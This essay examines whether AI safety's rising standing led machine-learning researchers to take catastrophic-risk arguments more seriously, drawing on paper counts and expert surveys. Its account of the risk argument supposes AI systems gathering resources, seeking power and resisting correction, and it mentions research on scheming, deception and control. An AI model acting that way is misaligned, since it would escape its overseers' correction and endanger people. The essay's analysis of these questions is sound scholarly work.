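# Does the rising status of AI safety make machine-learning researchers take its arguments more seriously?

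## The question, and how far AI safety's standing in machine learning has risen

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. It covers everyday engineering faults, such as a driving system misreading a road sign, and the possibility that very capable systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. For most of the 2010s, few researchers in machine learning (ML), the discipline whose methods produce these systems, shared the concern about catastrophe. As of 2026, several of the most famous ML researchers share it publicly, governments fund institutes to study it, and people can make a career of working on it.

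Has this rise in standing made ML researchers take the argument itself more seriously? Standing here means the esteem that a group or person enjoys among ML researchers, visible in endorsements, publications, jobs and trust. Such an effect would not be surprising, since people listen more closely to those they respect and are more willing to express a view when they risk little by doing so. But other processes could produce the same evidence. Researchers may have become more civil about the subject without taking the argument more seriously. The field may have recruited newcomers who already believed the argument, which would shift average opinion even if nobody changed their mind. AI systems also improved enormously over the same years, which could have changed minds regardless of AI safety's standing.

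### The argument and the two groups

The argument for AI risk starts from the fact that companies are trying to build systems that match or exceed people at nearly every intellectual task and act on their own for long stretches. Developers don't write these systems' goals by hand but train them by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, and a system can learn to score well in training while pursuing something its makers did not intend. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, the same means, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, are useful for a very wide range of goals. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction, and if it could out-plan the people overseeing it, they might lose control permanently. In the worst case, humanity would die out. Some critics hold that such systems are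 too far off to worry about, others that training will instil goals close enough to the intended ones, and others that weaker systems would show the fault first and give engineers time to fix it.

ML researchers are the people who publish at the field's main conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and a few others) or do equivalent work inside companies. Most of them do not work on safety. The AI safety community is a much smaller set of researchers, organisations, funders and online forums focused on reducing severe harm from advanced AI. Much of its early money and many of its early recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural-network research, now belongs to both groups, as do many doctoral students.

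### Five levels of uptake

"Taking an argument seriously" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion in this debate comes from running them together. It helps to separate five levels of uptake:

1. Granting a hearing. The researcher listens to the argument, or reviews a paper about it, without mockery.
2. Knowing the argument. The researcher can state its steps and the reasons people give for them, whether or not they persuade.
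3. Believing it. The researcher thinks the conclusion likely enough to matter.
4. Wanting more safety research. The researcher thinks that universities, companies or funders should put more effort into it.
5. Acting. The researcher changes their own work, or backs restraint, for instance regulation that would bind their own employer.

The levels are numbered, but a person can reach a later one without the earlier ones. A doctoral student may take up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, because the topic is lively and the jobs are good, perhaps without any change in belief. An engineer may want more safety research because reliable products sell. Many people believe a grim forecast and carry on as before. So a rise in AI safety's standing could change one level and not the others. The hearing is surely the easiest to change, because listening takes ten minutes,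 while restraint could mean losing a project or a job.

Different kinds of evidence also bear on different levels. Conference programmes show what people work on. Surveys can show what researchers know, believe and want for the field, as far as they answer honestly. The best evidence of whether researchers give the arguments a hearing is often the recollection of someone who asked for one.

### A hopeful hypothesis

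Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the most optimistic account of how standing might work. In *Richard Ngo's shortform*, a thread of brief notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he sketched two futures for the safety community as a comment on the debate about pausing AI development.

In the hopeful future, the safety community becomes the group that knows most about cutting-edge ML systems. The most gifted young ML researchers keep joining its gatherings because anyone who wants to "nerd out about the models" goes there. Ngo compares the atmosphere to early hacker culture, with its hackathons, playful demonstrations and constant flow of ideas. Everyone there picks up the core ideas about alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) as background knowledge. Daily contact with the models gives people good intuitions, which lead to good research, and once the public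 demands regulation, many competent and reasonable people are ready to staff the institutions.

In this account, belief in the risk argument comes unusually late. Researchers come to AI safety to work with technically strong colleagues. Because they respect those colleagues' competence, they listen to the argument and come to understand it, and belief and action are supposed to follow.

In the other future, the community comes to resemble the environmentalist movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most competent people in the relevant fields, and its members hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because they feel they would be contributing to the problem. Ngo called both futures caricatures. He also conceded that the community had never been close to the hopeful one, since its enthusiasts had preferred decision theory and the abstract theory of agents to ML. He worried that campaigning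 for a pause would push the community towards the environmentalist one.

Most people who reacted to the note seem to have disagreed with it, according to Ngo. One commenter reversed the note's assessment, arguing that a technical community might make steady progress that comes too late, or might speed up the race by drawing talent into capabilities research, the work of making systems more able. A broad movement might build coalitions, win legislation and redirect large sums, as parts of the climate movement did. Lukas Gloor objected that Ngo's hopeful picture ignores hazardous knowledge about capabilities, and that some people who love the technical puzzles lack the moral seriousness to hold back when they should. Ngo accepted that this was a risk but thought people in effective altruism overplayed it. Another commenter, who tinkered with AI agents, doubted the note's premise, saying that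 researchers and open-source developers outside the safety community were at least as practised with the models because they were less restrained about releasing things. Ngo replied that he was describing a possible future, not the present.

The note is a conjecture without data, and its author disclosed that he worked for a company with a stake in the matter. It does make three claims that could be tested: technical respect should draw ML researchers in, those who come should adopt the argument, and they should then work on safety more than on capabilities. Gloor disputes the third claim, and if he is right, success at the first two steps could make matters worse.

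Ngo also describes only one kind of standing, the kind a group earns by knowing the systems better than anyone else. AI safety gained much of its standing in other ways.

### From fringe to official subject

In the early 2010s, the argument for AI safety reached machine learning mostly from outside the field. Stephen Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an article on the subject in April 2014. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence* later that year, and Elon Musk spoke out about it in the autumn. Russell was the exception, an AI researcher who had co-written the standard textbook on AI and had raised the subject in 2013 on a panel at IJCAI, a leading AI conference.

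David Krueger, who entered the field to take part in the rise of deep learning, tried from the start to interest his colleagues in the risk. By his account, researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy. Russell's intervention gave Krueger some hope, since nobody could call Russell an amateur, but by then he already expected that persuading them would be hard. The people around him saw Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approaches that ML had pushed aside, so Russell's standing in AI at large did not carry over to ML. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Bengio, who would later share the Turing Award for deep learning, all played down the danger in those years. Andrew Ng, another leading figure, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

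Two documents then made the subject easier to discuss. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Well-known AI researchers signed it, which they could do without thinking a catastrophe likely. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, including staff of Google and OpenAI, released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper recast the worry as faults that researchers could study in ordinary ML systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or one that blocks its own camera so that it sees no mess. At about the same time, a top ML conference held its first workshop on AI safety.

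Krueger writes that the mockery then largely stopped, but the reaction that replaced it puzzled him. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he worked on preventing AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would call this cool and mention their own work on, say, computer vision. When asked whether they were worried, they would say not really. Krueger came to feel that people were treating him like a member of a cult, politely changing the subject. Bengio had by then moved from calling the idea nonsense to granting that it was a valid concern that a few people might usefully work on, though more pressing problems came first. In terms of the levels above, AI safety's higher standing had won it a hearing and, in Bengio's case, modest support for research, but had hardly changed what people believed. Krueger thought for the first time in those years that the subject might be going mainstream.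 That hope came to nothing, and he writes that the pattern would repeat. He is a partisan recalling events of a decade ago, and his acquaintances were not a random sample, but he has little motive to invent polite indifference, since it flatters neither side.

Not all senior AI researchers extended this courtesy. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 blog post, discusses a New York Times report of a quarrel at a gathering where the writer Sam Harris had spoken about the danger of superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied on stage that the people on the worried side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the idea that people should start worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". He offered no count, so the remark is weak evidence of how many AI scientists agreed with him, but it is better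 evidence of what a senior figure could say without embarrassment three years after the open letter. The blog's author thought that ML researchers saw themselves as scientists and would scoff at any philosopher who called their science dangerous, and hoped that people doing safety research with ML methods could bridge the gap.

Official recognition grew quickly from 2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. In November the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. The Bletchley summit also commissioned a standing scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio chairs the report,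 and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and its senior advisers include Hinton, Russell and Andrew Yao, another Turing laureate. Singapore hosted exchanges on research priorities in 2025 and 2026, and the second drew more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies.

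These documents should not be read as endorsements of the risk argument. The report by Bengio and colleagues covers eight kinds of risk, including fraud and effects on labour markets, and only one of them is loss of control. Its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who doubts much of the case for catastrophic risk, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily reflect any contributor's views. Official support can also fade. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

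### What the numbers show

A 2022 estimate put the AI safety community at about 400 full-time workers, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same method gave about 1,100 in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The estimator lists organisations and guesses how many people at each work on safety, so the totals are uncertain. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that the list gave his group 10 technical workers when it had closer to 18. A member of a Cambridge institute thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant questions. The list also leaves out most Chinese groups, but its largest omission is researchers in universities and companies who work on safety under another label.

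Even an exact count of AI safety researchers would be weak evidence of the field's standing, because a field can grow on donors' money while the rest of machine learning remains indifferent to it. AI safety also remains tiny compared with machine learning as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 5,286 papers accepted at NeurIPS alone in 2025, up from 1,898 in 2020.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Almost any topic grew in that decade, so shares of papers are more informative than totals. The newest figures on safety come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 project that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was assigned to AI safety, reliability and truthfulness,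 ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with a particularly steep rise between 2023 and 2024. The number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999, and the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Had the share stayed at its 2019 level, the two conferences counted for 2026 would have accepted around 36 safety papers.

This change is the best evidence that AI safety has become an established topic in machine learning. How far it shows that researchers take the risk argument seriously depends on what the papers are about. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, alignment training for 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) for 298, and red-teaming (the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave) for 286. Those four topics make up nearly three quarters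 of the total, and all of them are as useful to someone who wants a chatbot that follows instructions and does not embarrass its owner as to someone worried about losing control of AI. Few papers are on topics that make little sense without the risk argument. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on control (methods for using a system safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers) and 5 on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in order to study them). Together these are about 2 per cent of the safety papers.

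Conference proceedings undercount such work, since much of it appears as preprints, reports and forum posts. The people who made the classification admit that its borders are fuzzy, and they found language models poor at judging how relevant a paper is to existential risk. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) shows how broadly the label is used. It traces growing output back to 2016, and its most prominent themes include safe reinforcement learning, which means teaching a system by trial and error without letting the errors do damage.

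*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* tracks a list of safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to one of them, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available, or about 16 per cent. Nine papers are a weak baseline, and the method misses an estimated tenth of affiliations, but most of the growth plainly comes from people outside the dedicated safety community. This may mean that ordinary ML researchers took the arguments seriously enough to change their own work. Or they may have moved to the topic, as they would to any busy area, because it became useful, fundable and publishable after chatbots reached the market. Abstracts cannot settle which, because authors seldom explain in them why they chose a subject.

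Safety's share is lower when the search covers the whole AI literature and not only the top conferences. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), used a very broad definition of safety and a trained classifier, and found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent over the period but was still only about 2 per cent of AI research. The data end before the 2024 jump. Citations come closer to measuring esteem, and the average safety article had 28, compared with 16 for the average AI article. But researchers cite work for many reasons, citations between safety papers do not show respect from outside the field, and a few famous papers may have raised the average considerably.

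Reviewers at the main conferences are mostly ML researchers judging their peers, so their decisions are evidence of AI safety's standing, but the available counts are not enough to show whether their attitudes changed. The counts give safety's share of accepted papers, and a test of attitudes would also need its share of submissions. The three conferences accepted between 20 and 30 per cent of all submissions throughout. The published shares are consistent with two explanations. Safety submissions may have fared no better or worse than others, in which case the whole rise reflects what people chose to write, and reviewers treated the topic as normal from the beginning. Or they may have fared badly in 2019 and well in 2026, in which case reviewers changed.

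### Trust in organisations

The remaining indicator is a survey of researchers from September and October 2019, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). The team wrote to 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least in part. Respondents imagined that an organisation was in a position to strongly shape advanced AI and rated how much they trusted it to do so in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations drawn at random from a longer list, so each score rests on roughly 100 to 130 answers.

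| Organisation | Mean trust (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | 2.12 |
| Intergovernmental research body (similar to CERN) | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| All technology companies, average | 0.98 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies on the list that had made safety part of their public purpose. Both scored well above the average for technology companies, but Facebook and three Chinese companies pull that average down. Neither had a clear advantage over the better-regarded American firms. OpenAI scored 0.07 points higher than Microsoft, with a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08 on each score, and DeepMind was level with Google, its owner. These scores do not show that ML researchers in 2019 gave companies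 extra trust for professing a concern with safety. The researchers did trust bodies without a product to sell, such as scientific associations, and they trusted the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, almost as much.

The survey did not ask respondents to rate any dedicated safety organisation, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, an early home of the risk argument, or the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where several of the survey's authors worked. It predates ChatGPT, the founding of Anthropic and OpenAI's growth into a commercial giant, so its scores for companies may have little bearing on 2026. It also measured trust in organisations to act in the public interest, not belief in their claims about risk. Respondents had lower citation records than non-respondents and more often worked in universities, which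 could bias the results against companies.

Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how familiar they were with AI safety research, which bears on whether they knew its arguments. Only 3 per cent had never come across it, and 15 per cent called themselves very familiar, the option meant for people who had worked on it. Most were in between. But the questionnaire described safety research as work on robustness, trustworthiness and doing what the operator intends, with interpretability among the examples, so a respondent could know that work well without having met the argument about instrumental convergence.

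### Topic, people, organisations

Some of these indicators track the standing of AI safety as a topic, and others track the standing of the people who work on it. The topic's share of papers has risen by a large and well-documented amount. The evidence about people in the safety community is thinner. The headcount shows that there are more of them, but not how other ML researchers rate them as scientists. Bengio and Hinton lend the cause enormous prestige, which they earned through their work on neural networks long before they joined.

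The prestige of organisations that do safety work does not come only from that work. In the early 2010s, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who wanted to work on alignment or interpretability found more resources, research time and prestige at companies such as DeepMind than at universities. Such companies are best known for what their systems can do, so a young researcher who admires one may be admiring the capabilities that the safety community fears.

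A researcher can respect AI safety as a topic without respecting the people or companies associated with it. The same person may publish on interpretability, think the safety community a little cultish and distrust OpenAI. Ngo's hypothesis is about esteem for the community, since it depends on the community knowing the models better than anyone else does. But the strongest evidence of rising status is for the topic, and by 2026 people outside that community were writing most of the papers on it.

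## What surveys show about how seriously researchers take the arguments

A topic can spread through machine learning without changing researchers' minds about catastrophe, so surveys are the most direct way to find out what they think. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016, sending it to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts belongs to the AI safety community, and two of that community's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the research on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. People concerned about AI risk therefore chose the questions, though that is no reason to distrust the answers.

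*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio published a detailed account of them. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues measured researchers' trust in organisations and also covered safety research and the effects of advanced AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the forecasts that 296 researchers made in 2019.

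ESPAI asks when there will be an even chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning machines that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It has two main questions about the worst outcomes. The impact question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist one day and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The general question, which AI Impacts added after 2016, asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

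| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | ESPAI | Zhang and colleagues | ESPAI | ESPAI | ESPAI |
| Respondents | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17–20% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | Six venues | Six venues |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
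| Median chance of an extinction-level outcome | 5% (impact question) | 2% (impact question) | 5% (both questions) | 5% (both questions) | 10% (general question) |
| Even chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Preferred pace of AI progress: slower / current / faster | – | – | – | 35 / 27 / 39% | 34 / 29 / 34% |

The response rate for 2019 is a range because Zhang and colleagues counted 3,030 invitations, whereas Grace and colleagues give 2,652 for the same survey. Almost all the questions in 2023 were the same as in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so wording explains little of the change between those rounds. Sample size is a bigger problem because most questions went to only a random part of the sample. The one about safety research was answered by 167 people in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. The last two rounds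 also added authors from ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, but Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 the NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full sample.

A more serious limit is that the table compares different groups of authors, so newcomers could account for some of the change. Many people who published in 2023 had not entered the field in 2016. The 2019 team resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, which *Forecasting AI Progress* describes as a first for a survey of this kind, but the figures in the table don't follow individuals.

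### Support for safety research rose early

The largest change is in how many researchers want more safety research. Just under half did in 2016, and 72 per cent did in 2024. Zhang and colleagues had already found 68 per cent in 2019, though they described safety research broadly, which may have won support from people who would have hesitated at a description in terms of risk. But ESPAI also found 68 per cent in 2022, so the rise doesn't depend on the 2019 figure. Chance would very rarely produce the 19-point gap between 2016 and 2022, even with the small early samples, but the two-point change from 2022 to 2023 is well within sampling error.

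Support for safety research was already close to its present level in the 2022 round, which closed in early August, before the release of ChatGPT, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the founding of the safety institutes. Those events are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise. It fits better with the period after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", when the subject gained a vocabulary and workshops that ML researchers recognised as their own. But AI systems also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and the surveys cannot separate the effect of that progress from the effect of the new vocabulary and workshops.

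It is also unclear how far these figures reflect support for the risk argument. ESPAI defines safety research as any AI-related research that mainly aims to minimise the potential risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. A researcher who worries about deepfakes or unreliable medical software can want more of it without believing that people will lose control of AI systems. In 2023, half the respondents saw an extra example, about bias in AI, and it made no difference to the results.

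### How likely researchers think extinction is

Support for safety research has not risen together with fear of catastrophe, as it should have if fear were the cause. Between 2016 and 2019, when support apparently jumped, the median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 5 to 2 per cent. By 2022 it was back at 5. The median chance of an extremely good outcome changed more, from 20 per cent in both 2016 and 2019 to 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023, as Grace and colleagues report. Researchers seem to have become less optimistic, without the typical researcher giving more weight to disaster.

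Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys comes close to testing whether a sudden rise in standing changes beliefs. In the fourteen months between them, two widely signed open letters and the first serious attempts at regulation put AI risk in the news, and researchers brought their forecast for HLMI forward by 13 years. Yet the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The fall may not be real, because more than a quarter of respondents abandoned the survey in 2022, compared with 5 per cent in 2023. If the least interested people dropped out, the 2022 figures were too high. Even so, there is no sign in these answers of a surge in belief during the months when it should have been easiest to see.

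The 2024 round appears to show a rise. The median answer to the general question doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent, but a small shift in responses was enough to cause this. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10 or above. In 2023 different respondents saw three versions of the extinction question. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent gave an answer of at least 10 per cent, or about 47 per cent across all three. In 2024 the combined figure was 51 per cent, according to Portfolio. The mean answer to the general question rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. With more than a thousand answers in each year, sampling error would not often produce a shift of four or five respondents in every hundred, but a change in who responded could easily do so, since the response rate fell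 by a third.

Researchers also disagree widely, which no single figure can show. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles from a December 2024 survey whose median matches ESPAI's. A quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. At the very least, ML researchers have no typical opinion for the median to describe.

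Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. If the field had been filling up with young people who were already worried, we would expect them to give higher probabilities than older researchers. This is evidence against selection as the main influence on belief, but it is weak because older researchers also choose whether to stay in the field and whether to answer surveys.

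### Russell's argument

A respondent's probability of extinction reveals little about which argument they have in mind, if any. ESPAI also includes questions about a particular argument. Respondents read a summary of a 2014 passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He argues that designers will leave something they care about out of the goal they give a system, and that a sufficiently capable system will sacrifice whatever they left out if that serves the goal. Respondents then judge whether the argument points to an important problem, how valuable it is to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it is.

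Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 41 per cent of respondents called the problem very important and another 13 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. A similar majority, 57 per cent, thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The pattern was the same in 2022, and in both years respondents rated the problem as more important, urgent and difficult than those surveyed in 2016 had.

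This is probably the best survey evidence that researchers came to take an argument, and not just a topic, more seriously. But Russell's statement can be read as describing an ordinary engineering fault. People who train systems by reward often see them score points in ways nobody intended. The surveys also took place while language models were giving many more people direct experience of systems that followed instructions too literally.

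Researchers can consistently call a problem important and want society to do more safety research, yet decline to rank the problem above others, because the questions use different baselines. The question about safety research compares the desired amount with the present amount, which the Emerging Technology Observatory put at about 2 per cent of AI research. Someone could want that share to double and still think that the other 96 per cent of AI research should be on other topics. The Russell question compares one problem with all the others in AI, including the respondent's own, and few people choose a research topic that they consider less valuable than the alternatives. It is also easier to say that society should do more than to say that one's own field has its priorities wrong.

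The word "today" also matters, because someone who expected HLMI around 2047 could reasonably think that researchers in 2040 would make faster progress on the problem, with something close to the real systems to work on. The problem's difficulty could strengthen that view, since an hour spent on a hard problem with no obvious starting point may achieve less than an hour spent elsewhere. This reason for waiting should weaken as researchers come to expect HLMI sooner.

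Another explanation is that many researchers accept the beginning of the risk argument and doubt the rest. In 2023 Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. The median answer was an even chance or better for every trait except "take actions to attain power", which is the step that leads from a badly chosen goal to a loss of control. Respondents were only a little less doubtful about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016 half of them thought the argument for it unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29 per cent thought it likely. In 2022 and 2023 the median answer was an even chance. A researcher with these views could sincerely call Russell's problem very important and still expect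 engineers to cope with it.

### What researchers mention without a prompt

ESPAI's respondents consider extinction because the survey asks them about it. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and included an open question about their concerns. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. A few months later, half the respondents to ESPAI gave an outcome that severe at least a 10 per cent chance.

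The two results are compatible. Suppose a researcher is nearly certain that AI will flood public debate with falsehoods in the next few years, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will ever cause human extinction or lasting disempowerment. She would answer "10" in ESPAI, but if asked an open question about her main worry, she would mention misinformation, which is closer, more likely and more familiar. ESPAI's general question has no deadline and includes outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered. Portfolio gives much the same explanation, and adds that the surveys used different samples and methods.

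ESPAI shows a similar ranking. In 2024, 83 per cent of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 per cent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 and 43 per cent thought so of two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. So even among people who had been prompted to consider catastrophe, fewer were concerned about it than about harms that were already visible.

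Still, it is odd to assign a 10 per cent chance to the end of humanity and not think of it first. Someone who believed their house had a one-in-ten chance of burning down would probably mention it when asked about their worries. One explanation is that people give severity less weight in everyday thinking than they would in a calculation of expected harm. Another is that many respondents have little confidence in their probability, having produced it on the spot because the survey asked for a number. Grace and colleagues report that only 10.3 per cent of their 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, which favours the second explanation. They also found that people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. This could mean that studying the arguments persuades people, or that worried people study them more.

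The UCL team concluded, in remarks quoted by Tech Brew (2025), that a few powerful people drown out a wide range of views among researchers, and that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, with more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. Grace and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from ESPAI, that concern about existential risk extends well beyond a small number of prominent experts. Both can be right, because many researchers grant that the risk exists but few have made it their own concern. The UCL team ran its survey only once, so it cannot show whether 3 per cent is more or less than a similar question would have found in 2016.

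### The dispute over method

Thomas Dietterich, an ML researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of ESPAI's questions were written from the perspective of existential risk. Repeated questions about HLMI, extinction and intelligence explosions may suggest to respondents that these are normal concerns. Respondents who consider the whole idea misconceived have no obvious way to say so except by answering zero or quitting the survey.

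ESPAI's own results show that wording can change answers a great deal, so a researcher's "5 per cent" should not be treated as a measurement. In 2023, the combined forecast for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 17 years away when respondents gave a number of years, but 34 when they gave probabilities for fixed dates. In 2024, respondents expected machines to be able to do all tasks by 2042 but all occupations only by 2098, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks. In another team's experiment, cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

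AI Impacts has a good reply to the complaint that its result on extinction depends on one badly phrased question. It points out in the *FAQ* on its methods that everyone who completed the survey was asked two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction, drawn from four different wordings. In 2023 three of the wordings produced a median of 5 per cent and the other a median of 10. This doesn't answer Dietterich, whose objection applies to all four wordings. In 2022 other researchers asked 327 computational linguists a different question, whether they agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues note that 36 per cent agreed.

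The other main objection is non-response. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Grace and colleagues tried to guard against this by paying participants and revealing little about the content before people agreed to take part. They also compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. A tenth of respondents had thought extensively about the subject, and Grace and colleagues argue that this share would have been higher if people with a cause had dominated the survey.

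*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk, using a slightly altered version of ESPAI's general question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent in ESPAI, and their median was near 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. The audience differed from ML researchers in other ways, and it answered more than two years later. But the contrast makes it unlikely that ESPAI's respondents are mainly people with a strong prior interest in the risk, although a milder bias remains possible.

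A milder bias would overturn some of these results but not others. In 2023, 15 per cent of those invited took part, and 70 per cent of those who answered the question wanted more safety research. For that majority to disappear among everyone invited, support among nonrespondents would have to be below 46 per cent, or 24 points lower than among respondents. In the same survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and a gap of about nine points would remove that majority. In 2024, the response rate was 10 per cent and 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, so a gap of little more than one point would be enough. It is therefore reasonably safe to say that most ML authors want more safety research, but not that the median author puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent.

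Such problems distort trends less than levels, because a bias that stays the same in every round cancels out when rounds are compared. But the response rate halved between 2016 and 2024. If unconcerned researchers stopped replying faster than concerned ones, the field would appear to grow more worried even if nobody changed their mind. The 2024 sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies because, as Portfolio explains, these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names.

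### Support for slowing down

Researchers who favour slower AI progress commit themselves to more than those who only want more safety research, because a slowdown could affect their own work. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI chose which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change would affect all projects equally. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. A year later, support for a faster pace had fallen to 34 per cent, level with support for a slower one. Overall support for slowing down had not grown, but the share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

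A slower pace is easier to choose here than in practice, because all projects would slow down together and respondents do not have to consider whether a rival laboratory or country would take the lead. Even so, about two thirds of researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 did not choose a slower pace, although half put the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Some may think that faster progress will reduce other dangers, such as disease. Others may not have taken the probability they gave into account when they answered the question about pace.

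The only newer figures come from an online poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. More than half therefore favoured some form of restraint, compared with a third in ESPAI's 2024 round. The margin of error with 103 respondents is about ten points either way, so the gap is too large to be due to sampling error alone.

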